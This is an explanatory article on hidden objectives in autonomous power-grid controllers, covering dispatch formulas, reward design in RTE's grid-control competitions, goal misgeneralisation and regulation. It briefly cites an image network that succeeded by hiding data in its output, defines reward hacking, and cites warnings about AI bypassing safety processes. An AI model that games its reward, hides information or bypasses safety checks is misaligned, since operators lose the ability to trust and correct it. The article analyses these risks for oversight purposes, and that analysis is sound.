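# Hidden objectives in autonomous power-grid control and how to regulate them

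## How grids are controlled and why the objective matters

An autonomous power-grid controller is software that controls generators, batteries, switches or electrical loads without a person approving each decision. Engineers build it around an objective function, a quantity that the software maximizes or minimizes, such as total cost or the revenue of a single battery. They also give it constraints, which are limits it may not cross even if doing so would improve the objective. The objective is hidden when the people it affects cannot read it, whether because its owner keeps it secret, it is encoded in numerical weights, or training has changed it.

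A controller like this can do exactly what its builders intended and still raise carbon emissions, wear out equipment or shift costs onto people nobody considered. A regulator can try to prevent this by setting rules for the software before it connects to the grid, or by policing what it does afterwards. Hintze and Dunn (2022) frame the problem this way in *Whose interests will AI serve?*. The best real-world evidence on it comes from California's battery programme.

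### Keeping supply and demand equal

An electricity network's wires store almost no energy, so when someone switches on a kettle, the extra power has to come immediately from a generator or battery. If demand exceeds supply, the large spinning generators cover the gap with energy from their own rotation. This slows them down, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its standard value (50 cycles a second in Europe and Australia, 60 in North America). Small drops are routine, but a large one causes protective equipment to disconnect customers and generators, and losing generators can deepen the shortage and black out a region. Too much supply raises the frequency and causes similar problems.

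Control happens in layers. Within seconds, automatic devices on generators and batteries raise or lower output as the frequency moves, and engineers were using mechanical versions of these long before computers. Over minutes and hours a system operator takes charge of dispatch, the decision which generators and batteries run, when and at what output. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes the size of the task in ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025): about 1,250 generating units with 142.6 gigawatts of capacity, serving more than 27 million customers. Nobody could find the cheapest safe combination of so many units by hand. Operators therefore write dispatch as an optimisation problem and have a computer solve it every few minutes. For a single interval, and leaving out many details, the problem is:

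```
minimise     Σ C_g(P_g)                   total generation cost

subject to   Σ P_g = D                    power balance
             −F_l,max ≤ F_l ≤ F_l,max     limit of every line l
             Σ R_g ≥ R_min                reserves
             P_g ≥ P_g,min                lowest output of every generator g
             P_g + R_g ≤ P_g,max          capacity of every generator g
```

The sums run over all generators. P_g is the output of generator g in megawatts, and C_g(P_g) is what that output costs per hour. D is total demand, including the energy the wires lose as heat. F_l is the power flowing along line l, and F_l,max is the most the line can carry without overheating or endangering the network's stability. The operator cannot set F_l directly, because current divides among all the available paths, so the computer calculates it from the output and demand at every point on the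 network. R_g is the spare capacity generator g holds back in case another unit fails, and R_min is the minimum total reserve the operator will accept. P_g,min and P_g,max are the lowest and highest outputs at which the generator can run. A battery is treated as a generator whose output can be negative. It also needs a rule linking the time intervals, because it can discharge only what it has previously stored, less losses.

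An invented example shows how the objective changes which plants run. Suppose demand is 400 megawatts. A wind farm offers 100 megawatts at no cost, a coal plant offers 300 at $30 per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant offers 300 at $45. Coal emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour and gas emits 0.4. No line is full, and whichever plant is idle provides the reserve. If the computer minimises cost, it runs wind and coal, which costs $9,000 and emits 270 tonnes an hour. If it minimises emissions, it runs wind and gas, which costs $13,500 and emits 120 tonnes an hour. Both choices meet demand and satisfy every constraint, so the only difference is the objective. Adding a charge of more than $30 per tonne of CO2 to each plant's cost would also make the cost-minimising computer choose gas over coal.

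In a market, the costs in the operator's formula are usually offers submitted by the owners of generators and batteries, not costs the operator has measured. Each owner has its own objective. The rule for choosing among offers may therefore be public while the software that composed them is private. An outsider could read the entire dispatch formula and still not know why a particular battery was offered at $300 at six in the evening.

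### Controllers that learn

The computer in the dispatch example solves a problem that somebody wrote down. In reinforcement learning, the controller instead learns its rule by trial and error. ERCOT defines reinforcement learning as learning to make decisions by interacting with an environment and receiving rewards or penalties, with the aim of maximising total reward over time.

Take a battery. At each step the controller receives an observation, which might consist of the current price, the time of day, a weather forecast and how full the battery is. It then takes an action: charge, discharge or wait. A score follows, the reward, which might be the money earned in that interval minus the cost of the energy bought. Training adjusts the controller so that actions which led to high scores become more likely in similar circumstances. Over many thousands of simulated days this produces a policy,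 which is a rule leading from each observation to an action. In symbols, training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

```
r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …
```

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how heavily later rewards count. The later terms are what make charging worthwhile at all, since buying energy gives a negative reward now and a positive one only in the evening. Some methods estimate how much each action is worth in each situation and then pick the best one (Q-learning is the standard example); policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly.

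The reward is a proxy for the objective, and the two can differ. If an engineer rewards revenue but forgets battery wear, training will not penalize the controller for wearing out the battery. Such an omission is also harder to find in a trained policy than in the dispatch problem, where the cost function is a readable line of text. A modern policy is typically a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that the reward shaped but that do not contain a statement of it.

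### Hintze and Dunn's argument

Arend Hintze, at Dalarna University in Sweden, and Peter Dunn, an urban planning scholar at the University of Washington, approach the grid through megaprojects, which are very large public works such as motorways and power networks. They distinguish between building infrastructure and using it. Building involves a few large decisions, which engineers, funders and officials make slowly and with some public scrutiny. Use involves many small decisions, such as when to travel or which power source to draw on, and these continue for decades. AI can inform the large decisions, but people still debate and make the final choice within institutions. The small decisions are frequent and routine, and they provide the quick feedback that training needs. Hintze and Dunn therefore expect software to start making its own choices in how infrastructure is used.

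This leads to the distinction between advising and acting, on which most of the paper depends. A program that flags a possible tumour is advising, since a doctor still decides on the treatment, whereas a self-driving car acts when it brakes. Advice can mislead, and people may follow it without much thought, but somebody can still refuse it. When a system acts alone, the authors find it hard even to say where the decision took place, because it came out of some mixture of programming, training data and sensor readings. They call such a system autonomous, meaning that it engages with its surroundings independently of people, in ways its makers cannot always foresee. They stress that the word does not imply human-like intelligence or will.

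Their main example is a smart grid. They say grid managers pursue three broad goals, which are sustainability, low cost for both the utility and its customers, and reliability. Sustainability covers a larger share of renewable energy, lower emissions, less overproduction and smaller losses in distribution. Reliability means short outages that affect few people, and no damage to equipment. A utility might already use AI to forecast demand and the output of a wind farm. The forecasting program has a simple objective, which is to minimise the gap between predicted and observed values. But that objective doesn't help anyone decide how to act on the forecast. If the utility removes the human manager and lets the software run the grid, someone must specify another objective, such as maximising the share of energy from renewables or minimising the difference between what the utility supplies and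 what its customers consume.

Controllers with the same hardware and the same excellent forecast can make different decisions if their objectives differ. Suppose a controller can either sell wind power now, perhaps at a low price, or store it in a battery that returns 85 units for every 100 it takes in. A controller that maximises revenue will store the power only if the forecast price is at least 18% higher than the present one (1 divided by 0.85 is about 1.18). One that minimises energy losses will never store power that it can sell now. One that guards against outages will keep the battery full on a stormy night, whatever the price.

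At one level, engineers decide which controllers to build, and Hintze and Dunn treat this as an opportunity. Nobody can write a goal directly into a human grid manager, but engineers can set a controller's objective function, and the public could have a say in what it is. Hintze and Dunn also argue that an observer who can see how a controller distributes power, and may even be able to read its objective, can still be unable to tell why it acted as it did, because observers cannot see how a deep neural network gets from its objective to its actions. As evidence, they cite cases outside energy, including hiring software that discriminated against women and an image-processing network that did well on its task by hiding data in its output.

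The paper seems to use one word for two different problems. An owner may refuse to disclose an objective, which disclosure would fix. Or the objective may be public but the trained policy opaque, in which case disclosure helps little. Whether the second problem arises also depends on how the engineers built the controller. "Opaque" is a fair description of a neural network, but it fits the dispatch formula above much less well, because an engineer can check which constraints were binding in a given interval and work out why an expensive plant ran while a cheaper one stood idle. The paper acknowledges using "objective function" loosely, to include the training data that steer a classifier, and this makes the opacity look more general than it is.

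The paper also considers how multiple autonomous systems interact, using the example of self-driving cars at a junction. If the cars coordinate, they can leave smaller gaps and more of them get through, which saves fuel. But some cars will have to slow down to let others pass, and would have done better individually by pushing ahead. The paper compares this to a public goods game, in which each player chooses whether to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows and is shared equally, so a player who contributes nothing comes out ahead of those who contributed. Institutions and incentives can make contributing worthwhile for people because we know roughly what people want. We may not know what a given controller is maximising, so the usual incentives might not work.

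The same worry applies to grids. A fine for worsening a shortage will change a battery's behaviour only if its owner, or some training process, includes the fine in the battery's objective. There is also some evidence from simulation that mixing different kinds of decision-maker causes problems. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations of a working grid in which RAND researchers steadily increased the number of operators with AI. Past some point, the performance of the whole grid began to decline. The operators with AI were choosing from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to respond.

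Hintze and Dunn deny that sustainability has any single measure. It involves environment, economy and equity, which often conflict, and they think those conflicts have to be resolved through politics. Unlike a policy document, control software cannot leave the conflicts unresolved, because its objective must define success in numbers. Whoever writes those numbers therefore settles the political question, knowingly or not. Hintze and Dunn propose no measure of their own, which is consistent with their view but means that nobody can test a controller for sustainability as such. A regulator can only test it against particular quantities that a political process has already chosen, such as tonnes of CO2 or hours without power.

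From all this the paper derives two places where public rules can get a grip:

- Design regulation consists of rules on how a system is built, trained, documented and tested before anyone uses it. An everyday example is the crash test that a new model of car must pass before the manufacturer may sell it.
- Behaviour regulation consists of rules on what a system does in operation, which an authority enforces by measurement and penalties. The everyday example is a speed limit with a camera. The camera records how fast the car went and is indifferent to how the engine works or why the driver was in a hurry.

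Hintze and Dunn think that an effective approach needs both checks on design and limits on behaviour. Private builders have reasons to keep their designs closed, and a system whose design passed every check can still act in ways that nobody anticipated. Limits on behaviour can push a controller towards common goals even while it pursues a private one. Hintze and Dunn are fairly hopeful, and suggest that people can often control AI in ways they cannot control one another. However, they offer no measurements from a working grid to support this. They also say that the technical details of both their examples remain speculative, although they drew on applications that already existed or that others had proposed.

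### What runs by itself in late 2026

Four years later, the speculation has come true much more at the edges of the grid than at its centre. Owners of batteries and buildings already let software act alone. The operators who balance whole networks mostly use AI to forecast and advise. Their own accounts do not describe full autonomy as in the wind-farm example, where a learned controller runs an entire grid with no human manager.

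ERCOT, the most explicit of these operators, already uses machine learning to forecast how much energy Texas's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, over horizons from two hours to a week. It is also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Most of these errors come from bad input data, and the present rule-based checks have missed some for more than six months. None of these tools sends instructions to power plants. ERCOT lists using machine learning to speed up the network optimisation itself only as a potential application, and warns that its assessments are preliminary. Reinforcement learning for running batteries, scheduling plants and bidding in markets appears only in a table of possible uses across the industry. One reason ERCOT gives for the slow pace bears directly on hidden objectives, which is that engineers hesitate to rely on recommendations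 whose basis they cannot understand.

That account dates from August 2025. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a comparable account from the operator of the largest grid in the United States, is older and describes PJM's work as experimentation. Trade reporting suggests that not much has changed since. In July, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported on an American government programme that pays for AI tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In October, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven results and results that nobody can audit were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what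 an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

A large battery in Australia's National Electricity Market makes money by choosing when to charge and discharge. The market settles every five minutes, and few human traders could keep up with that around the clock, so owners use programs known as autobidders. According to RenewEconomy, an autobidder can monitor the market, estimate when electricity will be most valuable, and form a bidding strategy that it revises as conditions change. It can then turn the strategy into bids, send them to the market operator, and carry out the dispatch instructions that come back. Every large battery in that market uses some kind of bidding platform, but a platform may do any combination of these jobs, so using one doesn't mean that a battery runs unattended.

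The vendor Fluence opposed an Australian Energy Regulator proposal that companies disclose whether an autobidder had made each revised bid. Its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) said that a human trader often changes a setting and an algorithm then writes and submits the new bid, so most revised battery bids combine human intention with algorithmic execution. Fluence has a commercial interest in this account, but it is plausible. The batteries are still autonomous in the sense used here, because a person sets the strategy but does not approve each action. Fluence also predicted that many firms would simply label all their bids as made by an autobidder, which is indirect evidence of how common the software has become.

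The regulator has since addressed the more extreme arrangement, in which automated bids go directly to the market operator and the responsible company cannot verify or adjust them. In its August compliance bulletin, *Automated bidding and utilisation of third party services* (2026), the AER said that companies should maintain appropriate oversight and that their obligations are the same whether a trader, the company's own software or an outside firm produces the bid.

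Grid-scale battery capacity in the same market more than doubled within a year, to over 9 gigawatts, according to *How Australia's energy markets are evolving*, an update from the market operator, AEMO. In the second quarter of 2026, battery discharge set the price in 46% of dispatch intervals during the evening peak, as Energy-Storage.news' *One market into many* reports. The operator's formula still chose among the offers, but the battery offers that set the price quite probably came from programs with private objectives. Battery price spreads, the gaps between buying and selling prices from which batteries profit, fell 85% in one year, according to the same report. A policy trained on 2025 prices would therefore have met a very different market a year later. Hintze and Dunn's paper warns that training usually takes place before deployment and assumes that the environment will stay within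 a known range.

The information for the United States is less precise. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), an article by a law firm, lists bidding and plant operations among the growing uses of AI by power generators but does not state how often a person approves the result.

Smaller equipment can also operate autonomously. A virtual power plant is a large group of home batteries, car chargers or water heaters that one company's software runs as if they were a single power station. Nobody can approve every command to ten thousand devices, so people have to set the objective and the limits instead. The supply of equipment that could join these plants is growing fast in Australia, where household battery capacity rose by 41% in the June quarter of 2026, according to AEMO. That total also includes batteries that only their owners control.

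RAND describes AI that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and a separate application that moves consumption to cheaper hours, for instance by delaying a washing machine until the evening. Both have come into use in recent years. Researchers modelled their effect on one bitterly cold week in Europe. Adjusting heating and cooling more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%, while shifting consumption improved reserves and smoothed demand but barely changed prices. Because these results come from a model of a single week, they are better evidence of what the technology could do in an emergency than of what it has done.

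Official advice leans against giving AI much more control without supervision. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance for owners of critical infrastructure, warns of models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. It also stresses human decision-making and failsafe mechanisms, as SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports. In a control room, human decision-making can mean that an engineer approves each switching operation. For a battery that revises its bids all night, it can realistically mean only that someone set the limits beforehand and can turn the system off.

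## How a controller's objective becomes hidden

Suppose a city tells its electricity utility that a new fleet of batteries should make power cleaner without making it more expensive or less reliable. An engineer turns that instruction into a formula, which the utility treats as a trade secret. A training program uses the formula to adjust the neural network that runs the batteries. A resident who later asks what the batteries are for will probably be given the city's original instruction. That answer may be sincere but wrong, because the formula includes a value for a tonne of CO2 that the instruction didn't specify, and the network may not follow the formula anyway.

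### Turning goals into numbers

A controller's goal can leave people out even before anyone expresses it in numbers. In an opinion article for Utility Dive, Brandon Owens, founder of the energy commentary platform AIxEnergy, imagines an AI system that restores power after an outage. Its engineers trained it only to maximise economic output, so it might reconnect large warehouses before nursing homes. It would do this without malfunctioning, because its objective has no term for the people in the nursing homes. Owens says that cases like this are already entering grid operations, but he names none, so the example is only a thought experiment.

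A controller's behaviour also depends on what it can observe. A battery controller with no measurement of CO2 or proxy for it cannot respond to CO2, whatever its reward. *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, a thesis chapter that uses a simulated smart grid, counts the choice of inputs and training data among the ethical decisions in building a system. It argues that AI experts should not make those decisions alone, and that citizens need a description of the system that is simple enough to follow without being misleading. The chapter acknowledges that the thesis's own designers did not consult users or other affected people.

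For a learning controller, an engineer typically writes the reward as a weighted sum:

```
r_t = −( w_c·C_t + w_e·E_t + w_u·U_t + w_d·D_t )
```

C_t is the cost of supply in interval t, in dollars. E_t is emissions in tonnes of CO2, U_t is unserved energy (the megawatt-hours that customers wanted but did not get), and D_t is equipment wear, counted here in full battery cycles. The minus sign turns all four into penalties. A person chooses the weights, written as w's, unlike the weights inside a neural network, which training sets. If w_c is 1, the other weights are prices in dollars, and w_e is the reward's implied carbon price.

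Take an invented evening on which a small grid is 10 megawatt-hours short. The controller can start a diesel generator, which costs $3,000 and emits 8 tonnes of CO2. It can run the battery down, which costs $500, uses one full cycle and leads to 2 tonnes of emissions when the battery recharges. Or it can cut off some customers, which costs the utility nothing and leaves 10 megawatt-hours unserved. With a carbon weight of $50 a tonne throughout, the penalties are:

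| Weight on unserved energy ($/MWh) | Weight on wear ($/cycle) | Diesel | Battery | Cut-off | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 3,400 | 1,600 | 50,000 | Battery |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,400 | 4,600 | 50,000 | Diesel |
| 200 | 4,000 | 3,400 | 4,600 | 2,000 | Cut-off |

The physical situation and the goals the utility would publish are the same in every row. Concern about a battery warranty is enough to switch the choice from battery to diesel, and after that only a carbon weight above $250 a tonne would switch it back. Leaving a term out sets its weight to zero. Engineers also rescale terms to make training run smoothly. Dividing emissions by 1,000 without adjusting w_e also divides the implied carbon price by 1,000, and someone reading the code could easily mistake this for a routine change.

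### Scores and rewards in a public contest

A good public record of how engineers write such rewards comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE organised between 2019 and 2023. Contestants submitted an agent, a controller program that ran a simulated grid in RTE's open-source software Grid2Op. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, in which each test covered one week in five-minute steps. The agent received data on the flow on every line, the power drawn by every customer and the power supplied by every generator. It could change the output of generators, which is expensive, or reconnect lines inside substations, which is cheap and sends the current along different paths. More than 70,000 of these cheap actions were available. A line that stayed overloaded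 for too long disconnected automatically, which shifted its current onto other lines, and the run ended as soon as any demand went unmet.

The organisers scored each agent on the cost of operating the grid. They scaled the result so that an immediate blackout scored −100, an agent that did nothing scored 0 and an agent that got through the week scored 80. The last 20 points were for cutting operating costs further.

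Contestants could train on any reward they liked. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks of the 2020 competition with the simplest one, which was how long the agent survived. Some other teams combined several criteria. No agent earned the 20 points for cost. Baidu's reward had no cost term, but teams with richer rewards also failed to earn those points, and Marot and colleagues wonder whether the extra task was too complex or the incentive too small. Still, anyone who had read only the published score would have had the wrong idea of what Baidu trained its agent to do.

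The gap between score and reward was deliberate. A note in Grid2Op's code warns users not to use the operating-cost function as a reward. The reasons are innocent. Training seeks a higher reward, whereas a lower cost is better, and the function has not been scaled for training. Grid2Op's documentation, *Reward*, tells users that they can modify the reward to suit a training scheme.

Specialists describe the winner differently. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists what appears to be the same Baidu method as having used no reward function in training, with the load on the fullest line as its estimate of risk. Both accounts could be right, because Baidu finished its training with an evolutionary search, which can compare whole neural networks by how they do over a complete run and needs no score for each step. Even though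 the contest's organisers published the methods, a reader still has to reconcile two descriptions of what the winning agent maximised.

The organisers' scores changed with their priorities. In the first competition, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), agents earned points for spare capacity on the lines, and a blackout reduced the score for that scenario to zero. The 2022 edition, whose theme was carbon neutrality, gave agents seven batteries and the power to curtail wind and solar plants, which means ordering them to produce less. Yet *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) lists only energy losses, the cost of the agent's actions and the cost of blackouts in the score, with no separate term for emissions. The omission probably did little harm, because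 the theme was built into the simulated power stations, where fossil fuels supplied less than 3% of the electricity. On a grid with a lot of coal, the same score could reward an agent that causes high emissions.

In 2023 the organisers added a renewables term to the score, which rewarded agents for curtailing less. The code for that year's score, Grid2Op (2023), gives this term a weight of 0.15, against 0.6 for operating cost and 0.25 for warning human operators about failures the agent might not be able to handle. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, reports the final scores. The last column below shows what the totals would have been if the weights on renewables and warnings were swapped.

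| Team | Operation | Renewables | Warnings | Official total | Total with exchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 | 64.96 | 67.36 |
| Second | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 | 64.11 | 69.03 |
| Third | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 | 65.18 |

Moving about 0.034 of weight from warnings to renewables would have been enough to put the runner-up first. The teams might have built different agents under different weights, so the table doesn't show who would have won. But the official ranking depended on a judgement about how much a warning is worth compared with a megawatt-hour of wind.

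### Penalties added to ease training

An agent that loses reward only when the grid fails learns little on an ordinary day. Engineers therefore add smaller, more frequent reward signals. Most of these also encode a preference, although they look like technical aids.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, reproduce a reward by the contest team La Javaness. It starts from ρ, the load on the fullest line as a fraction of its capacity:

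```
reward = (2 − ρ) − penalty + bonus
```

The penalty is 0 until the load on the fullest line passes 80%, then rises in steps to 5 above 100%. The agent receives a bonus of 0.1 whenever it does nothing. If the load rises from 79% to 81%, the reward falls from 1.21 to 0.19. As long as the penalty stays the same, the bonus exactly offsets a rise in load of 10 percentage points. Whoever set these values decided, perhaps without seeing it as a decision, that leaving the switches alone justifies letting the load rise from 60% to 70%. Whether it does depends on how one weighs wear on the switches against spare capacity.

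Another reward in Van der Sar and colleagues' survey subtracts 200 for a blackout. For each overloaded line, it subtracts 50 times the fraction by which the flow exceeds the limit, so it subtracts 5 per step for a line 10% over. A blackout therefore carries the same penalty as 40 such steps, or three hours and twenty minutes, leaving aside the reward's other term and any discounting. A third reward puts weights of 30, 200, 20 and 3 on operating costs, overloads, distance from the grid's normal layout and spare capacity. Nobody can compare these weights without knowing how widely each term varies.

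There is a way to help training without changing the objective. Let Φ(s) be a rough estimate of how good a state s of the grid is, and add

```
γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Add up the discounted rewards over a run, and each Φ that one step contributes cancels against the next. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, provided that Φ is zero at the end. No action can change that remainder, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses shaping of this type in a system where separate agents act on individual power lines and a higher-level controller coordinates them. Training may still end at a different policy, because it does not always find the best one, but at least the engineer has not slipped in a new preference.

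Zetto and colleagues measured how much the choice of reward matters. They trained a controller on a small simulated grid of 14 substations. The controller was modelled on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through sequences of moves before making one. A perfect run lasted 8,064 steps, or four weeks. The controller reached an average peak of 7,937 steps when the reward was 1 while the grid was running and 0 for a failure or an illegal action. It reached 4,484 with the reward that used the weights 30, 200, 20 and 3. Zetto and colleagues think complex rewards contain conflicting subgoals, and they recommend the binary one.

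The binary reward clearly works for survival. But the controllers were also compared by survival, and the search picked its final action by the number of steps survived, so a reward for surviving had an advantage. The comparison does not show whether the other controllers wasted less energy or wore out less equipment. A binary reward is the easiest kind to read, but it gives no weight to anything it leaves out.

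Rules outside the reward can also set part of a controller's objective. In the baseline version of this controller, the search starts only when a line passes 98% of its capacity, and a hand-written rule returns the grid to its original layout once the highest load falls below 75%. These thresholds, which are not part of the reward, determine how much risk the controller accepts before acting.

### Secret formulas and published ones

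Owners have good reasons to keep a controller's reward function secret. Even in the 2020 contest, which offered prizes of $200 and $400 for openly submitted agents, the leading teams held back because they did not want to reveal their best work. A company that uses batteries to trade electricity has more to lose, since a rival that knew its objective could better predict its bids.

The software that clears electricity markets shows that such numbers can be public. The dispatch problem in the previous section had strict limits, and on a bad day no solution satisfies all of them. Operators therefore let the computer break some limits at a price. In simplified form, the objective becomes:

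```
minimise   Σ C_g(P_g) + M_D·s_D + Σ M_l·s_l
```

Here s_D is the demand left unserved, s_l is the amount by which line l exceeds its limit, and M_D and M_l are penalty prices. If M_D is $10,000 and M_l is $2,000, to use invented values, the computer will overload one line by a megawatt before it cuts off a megawatt of demand. That is a value judgement, like the weight on unserved energy in a reward. But market operators often publish their penalty prices and the form of the objective, so a generator or a consumer group can object to a particular number.

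The penalty price also remains part of the calculation, so an auditor with the operator's data can change M_D to $5,000, solve the same interval again and see what would have happened. The corresponding weight in a trained policy is used only during training, and changing it afterwards has no effect until the owner trains a new policy.

Some controllers combine a trained network with conventional optimisation. Artelys' winning agent used a trained network to choose how to reconnect lines. If that was not enough, it passed the problem to an optimisation that changed the output of power plants while minimising cost and carbon emissions. An auditor could read the optimisation much as they would a dispatch formula.

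A penalty in a controller's reward discourages actions that break a limit but, unlike a real constraint, does not rule them out. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about generative AI in operations generally. The controller may still break the limit if a gain elsewhere outweighs the penalty, or if its training data never included the situation in which the penalty mattered. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op, offers a constrained version of its tasks alongside standardised rewards. Stating a limit separately from the reward lets a reader see it, although a learned policy may still break it.

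Grid control has always been opaque to the public. Before computers, the reasons for a decision were in a control-room engineer's head. Grid software replaced this with an optimisation that has thousands of variables, which hardly anyone can read, and many of its inputs are confidential. Even a published penalty price is not much more useful to an ordinary customer than a secret neural network.

A regulator's engineers, who check on customers' behalf, can retrace a conventional dispatch decision but may not be able to retrace one made by a learned controller. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) ask how far experts could check an AI system against official requirements if a government had all the qualified experts it needed. They identify several areas that still need new technical methods, and point out that a requirement protects nobody if it can't be checked.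 Learning also puts the controller's owner in a position closer to the public's, because a utility can know every weight in its reward and still not know what the controller will do on a kind of day that was missing from the training data.

### When training produces a different goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained policy stays competent under new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one the reward measured, because the two goals nearly always coincided in training.

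In a hypothetical case, a utility wants its battery to absorb wind power, so it rewards the controller for every megawatt-hour charged while wind supplies most of the grid's power. The controller observes the price, the time of day, a wind forecast and how full the battery is. In the training data, power costs less than $20 per megawatt-hour in 1,000 hours, 970 of those hours are windy, and windy hours are rarely expensive. "Charge when it is windy" and "charge when power is cheap" therefore earn almost the same reward. The price is exact and the forecast is noisy, so training could easily teach the controller to follow the price instead of the wind. The engineers test the controller on other months from the same years, and it passes.

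Then some factories close, demand at night falls, and coal plants that are slow to restart sell power cheaply to avoid shutting down. Of the next 1,000 cheap hours, only 400 are windy, and coal is the main source in the other 600. The controller charges in all 1,000. If it takes 50 megawatt-hours each time, it takes 30,000 of its 50,000 megawatt-hours while coal is the main source. It still charges on time, stays within its limits and probably makes money in the evening. Anyone still calculating the reward would notice that the share of charging hours that earn it had fallen from 97% to 40%, but the trained controller can run without that calculation.

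Calling "charge when power is cheap" the network's goal means only that this description predicts its behaviour better than "charge when it is windy" does.

Nobody in this case wrote a bad formula, which distinguishes it from reward hacking, where a controller earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. It also differs from incompetence, which some agents showed in the 2020 contest. In the track that tested unfamiliar energy mixes, contestants trained their agents on grids with 10% to 30% renewables. Every agent failed in seven test scenarios, all on grids with 27% or 32% renewables. Those failures were obvious because simulated customers lost power, whereas a battery that charges smoothly from coal causes no outage. Publishing the reward formula could even make things worse, because anyone who read it would see that it rewards wind and might stop looking.

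Engineers can try to break the coincidence between wind and cheap power by simulating calm hours when power is cheap and windy hours when it is expensive, but this works only for coincidences that somebody thinks of.

### What explanation methods recover

Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, explain a single decision by a trained network. LIME varies that decision's inputs slightly, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output among the inputs, averaging each input's effect over every order in which one could reveal them. Zetto and colleagues recommend both for grid controllers, but only as future work. Shen and colleagues distinguish these local explanations from global ones, which describe how a system behaves overall.

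Either method would probably show that the low price contributed most to the constructed battery's decision to charge. This would be useful, because an engineer who expected wind to matter most would investigate. But the same result would fit a controller that minimises the cost of charging, one that maximises trading profit, and one that seeks wind power in a region where it is usually cheap, so it would not show which objective the controller has. Price and wind also moved together in the training data, so SHAP may, depending on how the analyst sets it up, attribute part of the decision to the wind forecast even if the network hardly uses it.

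Engineers can simulate the physics of a grid, which is an advantage over many other uses of AI. Every top-ten team in the 2020 contest had its agent try out actions in a simulator before choosing one. Engineers can use the same simulator to show that a certain line would have carried, say, 108% of its limit without the action. This explains what the action achieved but not why the agent preferred it to another action that would also have relieved the line, because that preference depends on the agent's objective.

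Controllers that search are easier to explain in this respect. Zetto and colleagues' controller compares possible futures and picks the branch in which the grid survives longest. It therefore still uses its objective when it decides, and an engineer could inspect the branches it rejected. A network that maps observations directly to actions leaves no such comparison to inspect.

Studying an agent over many runs reveals its habits. Marot and colleagues found that Baidu's agent used 299 reconfigurations at 18 substations, while the runner-up used 173 at 20. The third-placed agent sometimes made 15 reconfigurations in a row. They suggest that operators might prefer Baidu's moderate style. These habits are useful to know, but nobody could tell from them that Baidu had trained its agent on survival time alone.

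RTE's later competitions asked agents to warn human operators when they were likely to fail. These alarms made up 30% of the score in the 2021 edition, according to slides by Marot (2022). Marot argues that operators will neither trust nor deploy an agent that only acts by itself. Such warnings concern the agent's competence, so the battery in the constructed case would have had no failure to report, because it was charging exactly as it had learned to.

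## How meeting the objective can produce unsustainable results

The battery in the last example charged from coal because its controller had learned the wrong goal. A battery can raise emissions just as much when its controller does exactly what its owner asked. The objective may leave out a harm or measure it with a misleading proxy. A learning controller may score well on the objective without doing the job its owner intended. Controllers that each behave sensibly can also overload the grid by all making the same choice at once.

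### A profitable trade that adds carbon

Suppose a controller maximises a battery's trading profit. At three in the morning, power costs $20 per megawatt-hour and a coal plant is the marginal plant, the one that would burn more fuel if demand rose slightly. The marginal emissions rate, or the extra CO2 per extra unit of demand, is 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The controller buys 1 megawatt-hour. The battery loses 15% of it as heat, and the controller sells the remaining 0.85 megawatt-hours in the evening at $60 per megawatt-hour. A gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour then produces 0.85 megawatt-hours less.

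```
profit               0.85 × $60 − $20     =  $31
change in CO2        0.9 − 0.85 × 0.4     =  +0.56 tonnes
break-even price     $31 / 0.56 tonnes    ≈  $55 per tonne
```

If the owner had to pay for the added CO2, the trade would lose money at any price above about $55 a tonne. A controller that makes the trade therefore acts as if carbon costs less than that. A pure profit maximiser prices carbon at zero, but a controller that prices it at $50 a tonne would make the same trade, so observers can't tell the two apart from this trade alone. The upper limit on the implied carbon price also depends on the other terms in the objective. If the controller counts $20 of battery wear, the trade gains only $11, and a carbon price of about $20 a tonne is enough to stop it.

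In general, storage adds emissions whenever

```
e_charge  >  η · e_discharge
```

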